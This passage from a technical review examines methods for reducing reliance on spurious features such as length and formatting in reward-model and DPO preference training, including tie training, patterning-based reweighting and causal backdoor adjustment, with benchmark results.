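The 22-point gain under the reversed correlation is large, but it is harder to tell how much of the bias remains. A model that still relied on the irrelevant features should do worst when the correlation is reversed, but the model trained with ties did better there than when the correlation was suppressed. The test sets may differ in difficulty, or the model may have learned a slight bias in the opposite direction.

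In an earlier test with a small neural network, ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the correlation was reversed. Both tests used artificial data in which the researchers knew exactly which features mattered. Moya and colleagues name natural preference data as the next step.

The amount of tie data in these tests is also uncertain. The paper defines α as the share of ordinary comparisons, so the hotel experiment's α of 0.3 would mean that 70% of the data were ties. But a figure caption uses α for the share of ties, which would mean that only 30% were.

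### Choosing which ties to add

A tie has no effect if the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward. Some ties can make the problem worse. Suppose a policy rewards length strongly and bullet points weakly, and a tie pairs a long plain answer with a short bulleted one. The long answer has the higher implicit reward, so training on the tie lowers the weight on length but raises the weight on bullet points. If the ordinary comparisons differ much more in bullet points than in length, the total influence of the two confounds goes up.

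*Selective Tie Learning* therefore estimates the effect of each tie before using it. The full estimate depends on how strongly the tie pushes the policy and how the DPO loss resists that push, which takes a lot of computation for a language model. A rule that needs less computation is to train a policy on the original comparisons, then add the ties on which that policy has the largest margins in either direction. The researchers prove that, for small amounts of tie data, this is the best rule based on margins alone if the ties differ in the same directions as the ordinary comparisons, in a precise statistical sense. In experiments that included language models, both rules needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on the confound by about the same amount.

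### Biases that generated pairs bring in

Language models can easily produce added pairs, but these pairs may introduce new confounds. Suppose a model rewrites each chosen response at twice the length and tends to use certain stock phrases. If the labels are random, the rewritten version wins half the time, so the phrases do not predict the label. If the rewritten version always wins or always loses, the phrases do predict the label, and the reward model can learn them instead of quality.

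Wang and colleagues describe a dataset with this problem. In 22,624 of their training comparisons, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen response and a base model, which had no training in following instructions, wrote the rejected one. Some of the rejected responses printed in their paper contain stray formatting markers from the chat template. A reward model could get these comparisons right from the markers alone.

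Random labels do not help if the rewriting also changes quality. If the longer version of an answer is padded and tedious, calling the pair a tie teaches the model to ignore the padding. According to a comment exchange under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the first tie-training paper, if the developer judges equality by whether two answers look good on careful inspection, ties can reduce the influence of more superficial impressions but cannot correct errors in the inspection.

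### Reweighting by estimated effect

Wang and colleagues keep the original comparisons and change only how much each one counts. Their method, called patterning, needs a benchmark that measures the bias but not a definition of the confound. They use RM-Bench, where the more elaborate answer is correct on the Easy split and wrong on the Hard split. On the Normal split, the two answers match in style.

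The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons, then sample many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the data well.
2. For each comparison, measure how its loss varies with the loss on each RM-Bench split across the copies. If copies that fit the comparison well also do well on the Hard split, giving it more weight should improve results on that split. The estimated effect is called the comparison's susceptibility.
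3. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, and calculate the smallest change in weights that should produce it.
4. Train a new reward model from the start with these weights.

When the calculation gives a negative weight, the researchers reverse the label and use the weight's absolute value. This only approximates a negative weight. For a comparison that the model gets right by a margin of 3, reversing the label gives a gradient about 20 times as large as the negative weight would.

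They applied the method to the 2024 model Gemma 2 9B, with 74,508 comparisons. The first target treats each RM-Bench split as a whole. The second has separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. The results are averages over five training runs, except the length-only row, which comes from a single run.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
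| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, first target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, second target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |
| Based on length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The first target cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. Accuracy rose on Hard but fell by almost the same amount on Easy. It hardly changed on the Normal split, so the model did not get better at recognising correct answers when the styles matched. RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent check.

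The comparison with the length-only baseline is weak evidence that patterning outperforms simple reweighting by length. The baseline's weights are so extreme that it reverses many labels merely because the chosen response is moderately longer than the rejected one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a gentler version might work better.

As a side effect, the first target also lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these questions is a full answer and the incorrect one is a short refusal. The researchers found 2,112 training comparisons of the same kind, which teach a model not to refuse harmless requests. Patterning had reduced their average weight to 0.27 because it reweighted by length. Restoring their weights to 1 cut the fall from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain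 on Hard. The second target avoided most of this fall but lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Other models can reuse the weights, at least within the same family. With the first target, the weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Collecting better data can achieve much more. Wang and colleagues quote results for Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models whose developers selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million. Its Llama 3.1 8B model had high accuracy on all three splits, scoring 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. The much larger dataset probably accounts for part of that lead.

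### Adjusting for topic and task

Some confounds belong to the situation in which annotators gave their labels, not to the responses. In HH, for example, the annotators judging helpfulness and those judging harmlessness also wrote different kinds of prompts. In SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, each of 18 communities has its own topics and tastes. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to remove such effects with backdoor adjustment, a standard tool of causal inference. For a confounder u, such as the annotator's task, they want the probability

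Σ_u p(A preferred | prompt, responses, u) · p(u).

Suppose 80% of annotators judging helpfulness prefer a full answer to a refusal, but only 20% of those judging harmlessness do. If 90% of the labels on such prompts come from the harmlessness group, the full answer is preferred in 26% of the labels. Le and colleagues give each task equal weight, which raises the share to 50%.

Their loss does not make this adjustment. It inserts every possible task into the prompt in turn, but always uses the label the annotator gave under the actual task. With enough data, the policy fits these labels best by giving the full answer a share of 26% whichever task appears in the prompt, just as ordinary DPO would. To adjust properly, a developer would train with the actual task in the prompt and average the predictions over tasks afterwards. Le and colleagues report better results than DPO and a variant called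 β-DPO. If their code follows the published loss, the improvement must have another cause, such as the greater variety of prompts.

Even a correct adjustment depends on strong assumptions. Le and colleagues assume that the dataset records every factor that affects the prompts, responses and labels together. The adjustment also needs labels for similar prompts under every value of u, but people looking for helpful answers rarely ask, for example, how to hack a phone. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that preference data cannot justify the assumptions needed for causal identification.

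Backdoor adjustment also cannot remove a preference for length, because it averages over values the confounder could have taken for the same two responses, and a given response has only one length.
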